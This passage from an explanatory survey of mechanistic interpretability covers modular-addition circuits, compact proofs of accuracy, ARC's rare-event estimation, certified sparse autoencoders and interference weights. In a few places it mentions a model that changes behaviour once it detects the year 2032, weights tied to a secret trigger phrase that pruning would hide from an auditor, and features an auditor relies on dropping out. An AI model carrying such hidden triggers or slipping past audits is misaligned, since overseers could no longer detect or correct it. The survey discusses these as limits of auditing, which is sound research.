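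The two algorithms give the correct answer different scores. In the clock, the score is the same for every pair. In the pizza, it is multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which gets smaller as the two numbers move towards opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock face with k = 1, the scores are:

| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 5 + 5 = 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 = 2 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0 |

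The midpoint in the last row is the centre of the circle, as it is for 2 + 8, whose answer is 10. One pizza circle is therefore not enough to distinguish these sums. A network can solve this by using several circles, because numbers opposite each other on one circle need not be opposite on another.

Zhong and colleagues tested this by reducing the embeddings to one circle. In the model with uniform attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75 per cent. Its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and to zero for certain differences between a and b, as expected from the pizza algorithm. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4 per cent, compared with 100 per cent for the clock model reduced in the same way.

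The intact models give identical answers and their embeddings look alike, but the same edit affects them differently. This difference doesn't matter for predicting answers to ordinary sums, but anyone who wants to modify the network has to know which algorithm it uses, and they can't learn that from its test results or embedding weights.

Most of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained fit neither description. About 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers with perfect validation accuracy had embeddings that met their strict test for circles, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Some of the rest arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, which the researchers left for later study.

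McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which a few remainders can identify a number. For example, 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4. Each frequency in a network similarly narrows the answer down to numbers close together on one circle, and the frequencies together single out one answer. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. McCracken and colleagues derive this by assuming that each neuron follows a wave of a single frequency, and report that trained networks with one to four layers match it.

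This explains why the two algorithms succeed on the same task, but they still differ. The abstract description does not specify how a particular network combines a and b, and that determined the effect of removing circles.

Researchers have also disagreed about networks trained in the same way. McCracken and colleagues recount that one team extended the trigonometric algorithm to other mathematical groups, including permutations (reorderings of a list). Stander and colleagues then studied networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found a different algorithm, which sorts the permutations into classes. So a reading can be convincing and pass several tests while another explanation of the same behaviour remains possible.

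The trigonometric structure itself has held up well. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies that found circular representations in networks trained on modular addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a diffusion model that takes images of the numbers and produces an image of the answer.

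### Few layers, known inputs, one task

All three circuits are close to an input that people already understand. The curve detectors are only a few layers from the pixels, and each table in the one-layer transformer starts and ends with tokens. A second attention layer complicates this. Elhage and colleagues show that its attention scores depend on what the first layer's heads have written to the residual stream, for both the current token and the earlier one. The single QK table becomes a sum of many terms, some of which depend on the first layer's attention patterns and therefore on the text.

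The addition network was the easiest to check because it has only 12,769 possible inputs. Researchers later chose the similarly small task of finding the largest of several numbers because they wanted a mathematical proof about a network's accuracy. By contrast, a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^94 possible twenty-token prompts.

The analysis was also easier because modular addition has a textbook solution and the network did nothing except add. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) examined other modular operations and found exact analysis harder, because some of them have no known formula to compare the weights with. Even for addition, Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work, and they note that larger models contain more and larger circuits.

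Part of this also applies to a general-purpose model. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, uses one compact circuit both for ordinary addition and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. This gives some reason to expect correct answers to new sums, but only as long as the circuit is active and controls the output. The addition network contains little else that could interfere, whereas predicting a language model's answer also requires knowing when other circuits take over.

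## From a circuit to a proof about performance

Researchers can establish a network's accuracy with certainty by running it on every possible input, as Nanda and colleagues could with their 12,769 sums. The computation required depends on the number of inputs, however well the researchers understand the network. But if they know a circuit well enough to predict what it will do, they should be able to prove the same result with less computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers that output the largest of K numbers.

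### Finding the largest of four numbers

In the main experiment K is 4, so the model receives four integers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. It has one attention layer with a single head, no MLP, and a residual stream of 32 dimensions. The researchers trained 151 models from different random seeds. These models averaged 99.92 per cent accuracy over all 64^4 sequences, about 16.8 million. To check that the proofs carry over to other list lengths, the researchers ran them on another 604 models, covering four values of K.

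These models have the same three parts as the one-layer language models that Elhage and colleagues read: a QK table, an OV table and a direct path. The model answers at the last position, so the last number in the list supplies the query. The query hardly affects the attention score, which depends almost entirely on the number attended to. When that number goes up by one, the score rises by about 1.24, which multiplies its attention by e^1.24, or about 3.4. The OV table copies, so full attention to a number raises that number's logit to about 22 above the average of the others. Position has little effect.

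For the list 20, 5, 3, 10, the head gives nearly all its attention to 20. For 20, 19, 19, 19, it gives 20 only 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53 per cent, of its attention, and the three 19s share the rest. The logit for 20 is then about 1.5 ahead of the logit for 19. Entries in the direct path have a size of about 2.5, so they could reverse this lead if they affect the two logits differently. A proof has to cover cases like this, which a summary such as "the head attends to the largest number and copies it" does not settle.

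### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

Each proof combines a program that computes a number from the weights with a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

The exhaustive proof runs the model on every sequence. It gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion operations, and lists of length four were the longest for which it was feasible.

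A much shorter proof uses the way attention mixes values. Suppose the list is 50, 10, 30, 20. The model is correct if the logit for 50 is higher than the logit for every other number. Multiplying its lead over any one of them by the total of the exponentiated attention scores, which is positive, gives a sum with one term for each number in the list. If position has no effect, the sum for this list is exactly halfway between the sums for 50, 10, 10, 20 and 50, 30, 30, 20, so if the model gets both of those lists right, it must also get the original right. The researchers therefore need to check only lists with at most three distinct numbers, and they allow for position by assuming the worst order. They call this the cubic proof because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes about 34 million operations and shows that the models are at least 95.3 per cent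 accurate on average.

The cubic proof saves more computation as the list gets longer. There are about 10^36 lists of twenty numbers, but the computation the proof needs grows only with the square of the length, so twenty numbers would take about 25 times as much as four.

For the proof to take less than cubic time, the researchers have to group cases and assume the worst for each group. For example, they treat all numbers well below the maximum as if each had the most harmful OV effect found among them. This loses little accuracy because the QK table shows that the head barely attends to such numbers.

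Worst-case assumptions can also contradict one another. Suppose one part of the model contributes 0 when the largest number is odd and 10 when it is even, and another part does the reverse. The total is always 10, but adding the two minimums gives 0, because one assumes an odd number and the other an even one. If the researchers know that the second part depends mainly on the largest number, they can add its average for each case to the first part before taking minimums, which gives the correct total of 10. They call this the "mean+diff trick", and it doubled the bound in one group of proofs.

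Combining such choices gave 100 sub-cubic strategies, or 102 with the exhaustive and cubic proofs. These are some of the results, averaged over the 151 models:

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic with a simplified QK table | 4 million | 67.5% |

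The cubic proof is the most impressive of these because it needs about four million times less computation than the exhaustive proof and loses less than five percentage points. The next step reduces computation by only another factor of 16 and loses another 25 points. Simplifying the QK table saved no operations in a model this small, though it would in a large enough model.

The bounds also depend on how closely the researchers' account matches the model. Some proofs replace the QK table with its single strongest pattern, in which attention depends only on the size of the number. Among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be tighter for models whose QK table was closer to that pattern. The researchers could not shorten the part of the proof about copying because they had no account of how the model copies 64 numbers through 32 dimensions, so they had to multiply the matrices out.

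Sampling would give a tighter bound on average accuracy. If a model made eight errors on 10,000 random lists, a tester could say with 95 per cent confidence that it is more than 99.8 per cent accurate. The proof has no such chance of being wrong, and it shows that the model is correct on particular lists nobody has run. But a bound of 95.3 per cent leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million lists uncertified, although the average model gets only about 13,000 wrong. An auditor looking for rare failures would still have to examine all 790,000.

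### Structureless errors

The QK table is the product of four matrices: the embedding, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embedding again. Replacing the product with its strongest pattern causes only a small error. Replacing each of the four matrices with its own strongest pattern would take less computation, because it avoids multiplying them out. But the leftover parts, which Gross and colleagues call structureless errors, then look like noise, and without knowing how they combine, the researchers have to assume the worst case. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof established nothing useful about accuracy.

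Random matrices show how quickly a worst-case bound can exceed the actual stretch as more matrices are multiplied. A large square matrix with independent, normally distributed entries, scaled to leave the length of a typical vector unchanged, can still stretch some vectors to about twice their length. A bound based only on this fact has to allow for ten such matrices stretching a vector by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. Their product actually stretches vectors by a factor of at most about 5.3, because the direction that one matrix stretches most is rarely the direction that the next one stretches most. Multiplying the matrices would give this smaller figure, but a short proof is supposed to avoid that work.

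Gross and colleagues demonstrated the effect for matrices multiplied within one layer. They suspect that it also occurs across layers, and that there is often no short reason a human could understand for why the errors don't build up. If they are right, even a correct account of every circuit in a deep network might not give a short proof, because the proof would also have to deal with everything the account leaves out. Interference weights, discussed in a later section, are one possible source of what is left out.

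### Estimating instead of proving

One way round this is to give up the worst-case guarantee and estimate how errors typically combine. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, is trying to do this for a network's average output. If the output is 1 for a catastrophic action and 0 otherwise, its average is the probability of catastrophe. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, so random tests would not reveal the change in its behaviour.

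The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* sets out the conjecture behind this work, which is that every network has an explanation of its structure, roughly no longer than the network itself, that lets an algorithm estimate the average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same computation. The explanation may be incomprehensible to people, since only the algorithm uses it. Most interpretability research, by contrast, looks for explanations that people can understand.

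Knowing a network's structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that they are independent, the probability of all three is 10^−18. Estimating the separate probabilities takes about three million samples, whereas observing the catastrophe directly would take about 10^18. But this estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, which is a trillion times higher.

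ARC's main algorithm is cumulant propagation, which calculates how the activations in each layer are distributed without running the network on any input. The contrast detector from the first section is a simple case. Suppose the two pixel values are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. The difference that neuron A receives then has variance 2. The average of a ReLU applied to a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ is σ/√(2π), so A's average activation is 0.56. B's is the same, and the network's average output is 1.13.

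Calculations for a further layer would need more than these averages, because A and B never fire together. Their covariance, −0.32, captures part of this relationship. Cumulant propagation therefore carries forward means, variances, covariances and, if there is enough compute, higher-order statistics of the same family, called cumulants. In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its input is approximately normally distributed and a few orders of cumulants are enough.

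*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* proves that at a fixed depth, and for small enough errors, this method needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy, by a factor proportional to the width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLU. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most cumulants did worse than sampling.

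The method was especially good at estimating small probabilities. With about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 to within 30 per cent. Sampling with the same amount of computation would usually have returned zero. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has seriously optimised it for hardware.

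The theorem also gives weaker assurance than a proof about one model, because it bounds the average error over many random networks. The estimate for any particular network could still be far off.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened a public contest in 2026 to improve these estimates, because its methods break down as networks get deeper. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* predicted that the best algorithm would not use sampling. Entrants' reports from the first phase, which used random networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep, suggested otherwise. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the methods, described propagating cumulants and similar statistics as "closed as a competitor". *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reported that an estimator based on covariances did worse than plain sampling, and that the more careful sampler that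 replaced it scored 23 times better. *Bias–Variance Tradeoff Across Control Layers* described a hybrid that corrects a sampled estimate with cumulant propagation, so the weights may still help when they cannot replace sampling.

According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep. Their ratio of depth to width is the same as in ARC's successful four-layer experiments. ARC conjectures that its method's error depends on this ratio, so these networks should suit the method better.

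All these networks have random weights. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants can become important, and an algorithm that tracks only the low orders will miss them. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore hopes to give the estimator a record of training as well. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by one of its researchers, adds a reason from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide an algorithm in this way, reading them would be hopeless in the worst case. The same researcher says that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial case in which structure has to be found and passed to an estimator. ARC had reported substantial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer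 is trained.

### Certifying a stand-in for the model

In large language models, researchers often read features from a replacement network instead of from the model itself. The replacement might be a transcoder, which stands in for an MLP layer, or a sparse autoencoder, which reproduces the residual stream using many units, only a few of which are active at once. A conclusion about the replacement applies to the model only if the two compute nearly the same thing. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) gives the first formal bounds on the difference between them for language models.

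They call a transcoder TC δ-equivalent to the MLP layer it replaces, on a set H of activation vectors, if

‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for every h in H

The left-hand side is the largest difference in any single coordinate. If the MLP outputs (1.0, 2.0) and the transcoder outputs (1.1, 1.7), the largest difference is 0.3. For a sparse autoencoder, which is supposed to reproduce its input, the difference is between its output and its input.

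To build H, Ladner and Althoff paraphrase a sentence, for example by replacing one word with a synonym. They record the activations of a later word in each version and take the smallest box that contains them all. A verification program passes the whole box through both networks at once. It replaces each nonlinear function with a straight line plus a margin of error, which gives a value of δ that the difference between the networks cannot exceed anywhere in the box. A separate search looks for the point in the box where the difference is largest. The smallest valid δ lies between the largest difference the search finds and the verification program's bound.

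The certified difference is small in the first layers of GPT-2. For the sparse autoencoder at layer 1, it is typically below 1, about as much as paraphrasing changes the residual stream. The difference grows in later layers, so much that Ladner and Althoff doubt that the features can be interpreted meaningfully. The differences found by the search also grow, so loose bounds are not the only cause of the increase. The same trend appears in sparse autoencoders for Gemma, Llama and Qwen models.

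They then retrained GPT-2's sparse autoencoder at layer 6, adding a penalty for large differences anywhere in the box. This lowered the certified bound by about 90 per cent. The number of features active on an ordinary input also fell from about 74 to 14, but reconstruction became slightly worse. The median bound was still about 50, and the bound was above 870 for a quarter of the test sentences.

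Even when δ is small, rephrasing a sentence may change which features are active. Of the 20 strongest features on the original sentence, the researchers could prove that only 2 or 3 stay in the top 20 throughout the box, though the others may stay there too. Retraining improved this only slightly. Some of the instability may come from GPT-2 itself, which changes its next-token prediction on 21 per cent of the paraphrases that replace a single word. A faithful replacement should change its features when the model's computation changes, so the instability cannot be attributed to the autoencoder alone.

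The box also contains many points that no real sentence produces. One of the paper's examples is a request about how to "culture a sample". For this request, four of the eight strongest features in Gemma 2 2B's autoencoder relate to biology, and a safety auditor might rely on them to refuse it. Ladner and Althoff found a point in the box where all four drop out of the top eight. They searched the box directly, so this point need not match any wording a user could type.

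So far, the guarantees apply to one layer at a time. To cover a whole model, the range of outputs certified for each block would have to fit inside the box of inputs assumed for the next, and at layer 6 of GPT-2 the boxes are about five times too small. Passing one box through many layers does not solve this, because the margins of error accumulate until the bounds are too wide to be useful, much as Gross and colleagues feared. Even a replacement certified at every layer might have no feature for an unsafe behaviour, in which case an auditor reading its features would miss it.

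## Superposition and interference: why a large weight can mean nothing

A weight may have no function even when researchers know what the units at both ends represent. When a network stores features in superposition, their overlapping directions create virtual weights, some of them large, between unrelated features.

### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has to carry three features through a space with two dimensions and recover them on the other side. It can use three directions that are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). A later unit reads a feature by taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's direction. Multiplying each pair of directions gives nine virtual weights:

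| | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | From feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| To output 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| To output 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The network needs only the weights equal to 1. The other six exist because the feature directions overlap. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses the standard definition, under which two features interfere if the dot product of their directions is not zero.

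No other choice of directions would produce exactly the required table, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s everywhere else. When a table with three columns is a product through two dimensions, at least one column must be a weighted sum of the others. With the directions used here, the third column is minus the sum of the first two. No column of the required table is a weighted sum of the others.

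A ReLU on each output hides the interference as long as only one feature is active:

| Active features | Outputs before ReLU | Outputs after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Superposition therefore works well for rare features. If each feature is active on 2 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active on only 0.12 per cent of inputs. A network that gave features 1 and 2 a dimension each and dropped feature 3 would err on 2 per cent of inputs.

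Interference can also be larger than a useful weight. Suppose output 3 should respond to feature 3 with a strength of 0.3. The network can scale down the direction that output 3 reads, which changes the last row of the weights to −0.15, −0.15 and 0.3. The other rows still contain four interference weights of −0.5. Discarding every weight with a magnitude below 0.4 would keep those four and delete the useful 0.3.

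When five features are spread evenly around the circle, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so each feature adds 0.31 to the outputs of its two neighbours. A ReLU does not remove this interference because it is positive. The network can use a bias to subtract 0.31 from every output, but that also reduces the correct response from 1 to 0.69.

### Interference in toy models

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (2025), Olah, Turner and Conerly of Anthropic trained networks of this kind with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Earlier work had used such networks to study how features share dimensions. Olah and his colleagues treated the networks as circuits that should copy each feature to its own output, so they knew which virtual weights had a purpose.

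Interference can be defined in two ways. The first is the difference between each virtual weight and the weight it would have in an ideal network with enough room to avoid superposition. The second classes a weight as interference if removing it doesn't raise the loss. If the ideal weight is 1 and the actual weight is 0.8, the missing 0.2 is interference under the first definition, but the whole weight is useful under the second as long as removing it raises the loss. The second definition is easier to apply to a trained model because it doesn't require knowing the ideal weights.

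When the researchers trained a second network from a different random seed, its useful weights matched those of the first, but its interference weights did not. In this simple case, the useful weights were also easy to recognise by their size. The researchers then built a harder example, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated table of intended connections. In that example, the useful and interference weights overlapped in size, as they had seemed to in an earlier language model.

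Interference weights can increase the loss, so removing them can improve a network. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) describes a method that learns to rank a model's components, and its tests include Olah, Turner and Conerly's toy model. In that model, keeping only the top-ranked virtual weights brought the loss below that of the intact network.

Anthropic researchers had found a related problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a full-sized language model. According to Turner, Wu and Batson, many virtual weights in the model connected features that were never active together across millions of tokens. The Haiku researchers reweighted the connections by how often both features were active. They suggested that the unused weights were interference, but did not test this by measuring the loss. Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out that the reweighted values can differ greatly from the original weights and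 depend on the dataset, so they no longer describe the weights alone.

### The small transformer as six tables

Turner, Wu and Batson looked for interference in a model trained on real text, the one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights from the first section. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and multiplied out every path. An input is one of 4,096 tokens at one of 1,024 positions, so each table that starts from the input has 5,120 rows. The result is six families of virtual weights:

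| Family | What a weight connects | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to logits | The current token or position to a possible next token | 21 million |
| Tokens to features | The current token or position to a transcoder feature | 21 million |
| Features to logits | A transcoder feature to a possible next token | 17 million |
| Attended tokens to logits | An earlier token or position, through one of four heads, to a possible next token | 84 million |
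| Attended tokens to features | The same inputs, through one of four heads, to a transcoder feature | 84 million |
| Query–key | Two tokens or positions to an attention score, in one of four heads | 105 million |

These add up to about 331 million. With the transcoder's error added back separately, the expanded model gives the same outputs as the original.

The weights in a family cannot vary independently. For example, the direct connections from tokens to logits form a table of nearly 17 million entries, but they come from an embedding and an unembedding that together contain about 2.1 million numbers. All 4,096 direct weights from "IN" depend on the same 256 numbers in its embedding, so training cannot adjust one of these weights without disturbing others.

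The researchers' main example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". After reading as far as "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", even though none of its three paths gives "E" the highest score. The direct path, which combines the token with its position, gives its highest score to "Mrs", the attention path to "ely", and the MLP path to "ATION". The model predicts "E" because all three paths score it fairly high.

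The largest direct weight from the token "IN" favours "utions", which looks wrong because every letter so far has been a capital. In the training text, "utions" never follows "IN", so the weight can't reflect some obscure word that the model has learned, though someone reading only the weights might think it did.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner, Wu and Batson sort such weights from useful ones with two measures, effectiveness and helpfulness.

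*Effectiveness* is an estimate of the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the weight:

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a lists how much the weight adds to each logit, p is the model's probability for each token, and E is an average over text. The formula uses the variance because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities. For a weight w that leads to a single logit, it simplifies to

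effectiveness = ½ w² E[s² p(1 − p)]

where s is the activation of the unit that the weight comes from and p is now the probability of the one token it leads to.

Because of the factor p(1 − p), a large weight can have almost no effect. Suppose a weight of 5 leads to a token that still has a probability of one in a million, because other paths lower its score. Each time the source is active with s = 1, the formula gives ½ × 25 × 0.000001, or about 0.00001 nats. A weight of 1 that leads to a token with a probability of 20 per cent gives ½ × 1 × 0.16, or 0.08 nats, which is about 6,400 times as large. The formula is an approximation, but the smaller weight still has the larger effect when the divergences are calculated exactly, at about 0.065 nats against 0.000004.

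*Helpfulness* is the average rise in loss from removing the weight, so a negative value means the weight is harmful. In the example with a weight of 1, removing it lowers the token's probability from 20 to 8.4 per cent. The loss then rises by 0.865 nats if that token comes next and falls by 0.135 nats if another does. The weight is therefore helpful on average if the token comes next more than 13.5 per cent of the time.

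The weight from "IN" to "utions" can only do harm, since "utions" never comes next. But it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths make "utions" improbable. Since the weight changes the predictions so slightly, training does little to remove it. Among the weights from "IN", the one to "T" is the most effective and the one to "E" is second. The other top-ranked tokens are also plausible endings in capitals.

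Results for other features were mixed. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful and made sense without any sorting. For one that responds to the ends of French and other European words, the largest weights led to Arabic script. Ranking by effectiveness moved these down but left harmful weights among the helpful ones. The largest weights were also misleading for a feature that fires on newlines. Size is therefore sometimes a clue to a weight's importance, but not a reliable test.

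Across the whole model, nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful. In each family, the most effective helpful weight was at least about ten times as effective as any harmful one in the sample. Helpful and harmful weights were mixed together at moderate effectiveness, with no gap separating circuits from interference.

### How many weights are left

Turner, Wu and Batson estimated the effectiveness of every virtual weight on about 537 million tokens. They then removed weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text:

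| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

This worked much better than removing the smallest weights first. But even after the largest cut in the table, the expanded model still had about 17 times as many weights as the original. With only 1 per cent of its weights left, roughly the original's size, its predictions were much worse.

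A better ranking would probably not solve the problem. Measuring helpfulness for every weight takes too much computation, so the researchers measured it for a random sample of 7,765, using a billion tokens. On average, 47.6 per cent of them were helpful, though many of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. If the sample is representative, about 158 million weights in a one-layer model help at least slightly.

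The researchers estimate that 2.43 per cent of the weights (about 8 million) account for 90 per cent of the total benefit, and 13.6 per cent (about 45 million) account for 99 per cent. These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, and removing many together could have a different effect. In the sample, the harm came to about 8 per cent of the benefit. Interference therefore makes the weights hard to read but doesn't reduce the model's accuracy much.

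Turner, Wu and Batson conclude that identifying interference weights is "necessary but not sufficient for reading global circuits". Many weights remain after the interference weights are set aside, and they think this is because tokens and transcoder features are the wrong units for a short description. Suppose 1,000 tokens can end a word and 1,000 can begin one. Expressing the rule that a beginning follows an ending takes a million token-to-token weights. With one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", it takes 2,001: one for each token and one between the two units. The researchers have not found units that simplify the whole model this way.

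Researchers could also use learned weight components as units, but Turner, Wu and Batson expect similar interference when researchers multiply these components through the residual stream. According to the 2026 survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, nobody has yet tested whether such components separate circuits from interference in a network where the interference is known.

### Why an auditor cannot simply discard interference

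Both measures depend on the text used to compute them. Effectiveness can detect very rare effects: a weight that changed the predictions by one nat on a single token out of 537 million would score about 1.9 × 10⁻⁹, which is above the cut-off for removing 85 per cent of the weights. But about 16 million virtual weights scored exactly zero. A weight that matters only after a secret trigger phrase would also score zero if the phrase never appeared in the sample, and an auditor who removed the zero-scoring weights would remove the evidence of the trigger. Sorting weights this way therefore gives up some of the advantage that reading weights was supposed to have over testing.

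Interference also affects a network's output on unusual inputs. In the five-feature example, activating both neighbours of a feature adds 0.62 to that feature's output, which leaves 0.31 after the bias even though the input lacks the feature. Olah, Turner and Conerly mention the hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a network fail.

They still think that researchers can probably ignore interference weights when studying whether a model is aligned, since a model gains nothing from having them. But they are not fully convinced, and they say the question may decide whether this kind of global analysis is possible. Their assumption is reasonable when an auditor is looking for a goal or habit that training has reinforced, but much less safe when the audit has to cover inputs chosen by an attacker.

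### The case for reading neurons directly

Turner, Wu and Batson used a transcoder because they regard MLP neurons as polysemantic, meaning one neuron responds to several unrelated things. Much of the field shared this view for years. Cammarata recalls that when Anthropic researchers scored a small language model's neurons for interpretability in 2023, the median neuron got 0 out of 14. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that in Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, randomly chosen neurons were much harder to interpret than the features of a sparse autoencoder.

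Polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition, although superposition was the usual explanation for them. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of features at right angles to each other but not lined up with the neurons. If two neurons store one feature as (1, 1) and another as (1, −1), both neurons respond to both features, yet the features do not interfere.

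Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the best-known examples. In this account, a neuron first detects one thing and then comes to detect related things as training continues. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The neuron seems to mix unrelated things if you look at it only at the end of training.

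Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, whose last layer had been almost unreadable, using newer architectural features but the same size and training data. After retraining, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of particular kinds, but did not combine unrelated ones. These results seriously challenge the idea that lack of space makes neurons unreadable, at least in vision models.

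Each neuron has two poles, one for its positive activations and one for its negative ones. Cammarata's main figure for language models is an estimate, from preliminary audits, that roughly 90 per cent of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job.

Tigges and colleagues, also at Goodfire, give more systematic evidence from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They also traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output. They found that most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Most of a neuron's influence came from roughly the top and bottom 3 per cent of its activations. In this range, a model given only the neuron's description could predict its activations well enough to undo 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. The study also includes baselines that use random directions in place of neurons. If random directions were just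 as easy to describe, the results would not show that neurons are special.

Other groups have also found that neurons are useful units. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are". When the researchers kept about 200 neurons and set the other MLP neurons to their average activations, the model still preferred the right verb almost as strongly as before. Circuits built from neurons were about as small as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features.

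In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. In the later layers of the Gemma models they tested, these copies accounted for 58 to 83 per cent of feature activations. They were also the only features that reliably reappeared when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different seed.

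In the same study, neurons' strongest activations were as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but the full range of their activations was harder to interpret. Neurons also missed some narrow features. For 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature fired most strongly on the right phrase 76 per cent of the time, while the best neuron in ordinary models almost never did. Copies of neurons were much rarer in early layers.

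A model with readable neurons can still be hard to understand because it uses so many of them. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous inneratom-ai applied Goodfire's pruning test to 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 38 to 22 per cent, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

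The test also left part of Goodfire's model untouched. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts, and to one shared expert that is always on. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 7.8 per cent of neurons in the selected experts but all of those in the shared one. inneratom-ai puts the combined share at about 18 per cent. Ranking all the neurons together lowers it to 12 per cent for the same loss, so the neurons are still sparse, but less so than at the original 7.8 per cent.

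In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's descriptions also hold for jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns a model must learn from the prompt. Inputs like these are the ones an audit most needs to cover.

### Where the two positions conflict

Turner, Wu and Batson treat the neurons in an MLP layer as too mixed to read and replace them with learned features. Cammarata thinks researchers should study the neurons themselves and that the replacement is mostly unnecessary. The evidence now favours Cammarata's view for strong activations in later layers, but it is weaker for early layers, weak activations and narrow features such as particular phrases.

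They also disagree about how much superposition explains, but each could be right about a different part of a transformer. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (2026), Linsefors argues that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not among the neurons, because the stream needs much more compression and superposition everywhere would create too much noise.

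The result for "IN" and "utions" does not depend on this dispute, because the weight runs from a token to a logit without passing through a neuron or a transcoder feature, and nobody disputes what either token is. Turner, Wu and Batson chose this path partly because it should convince people regardless of which units they prefer.

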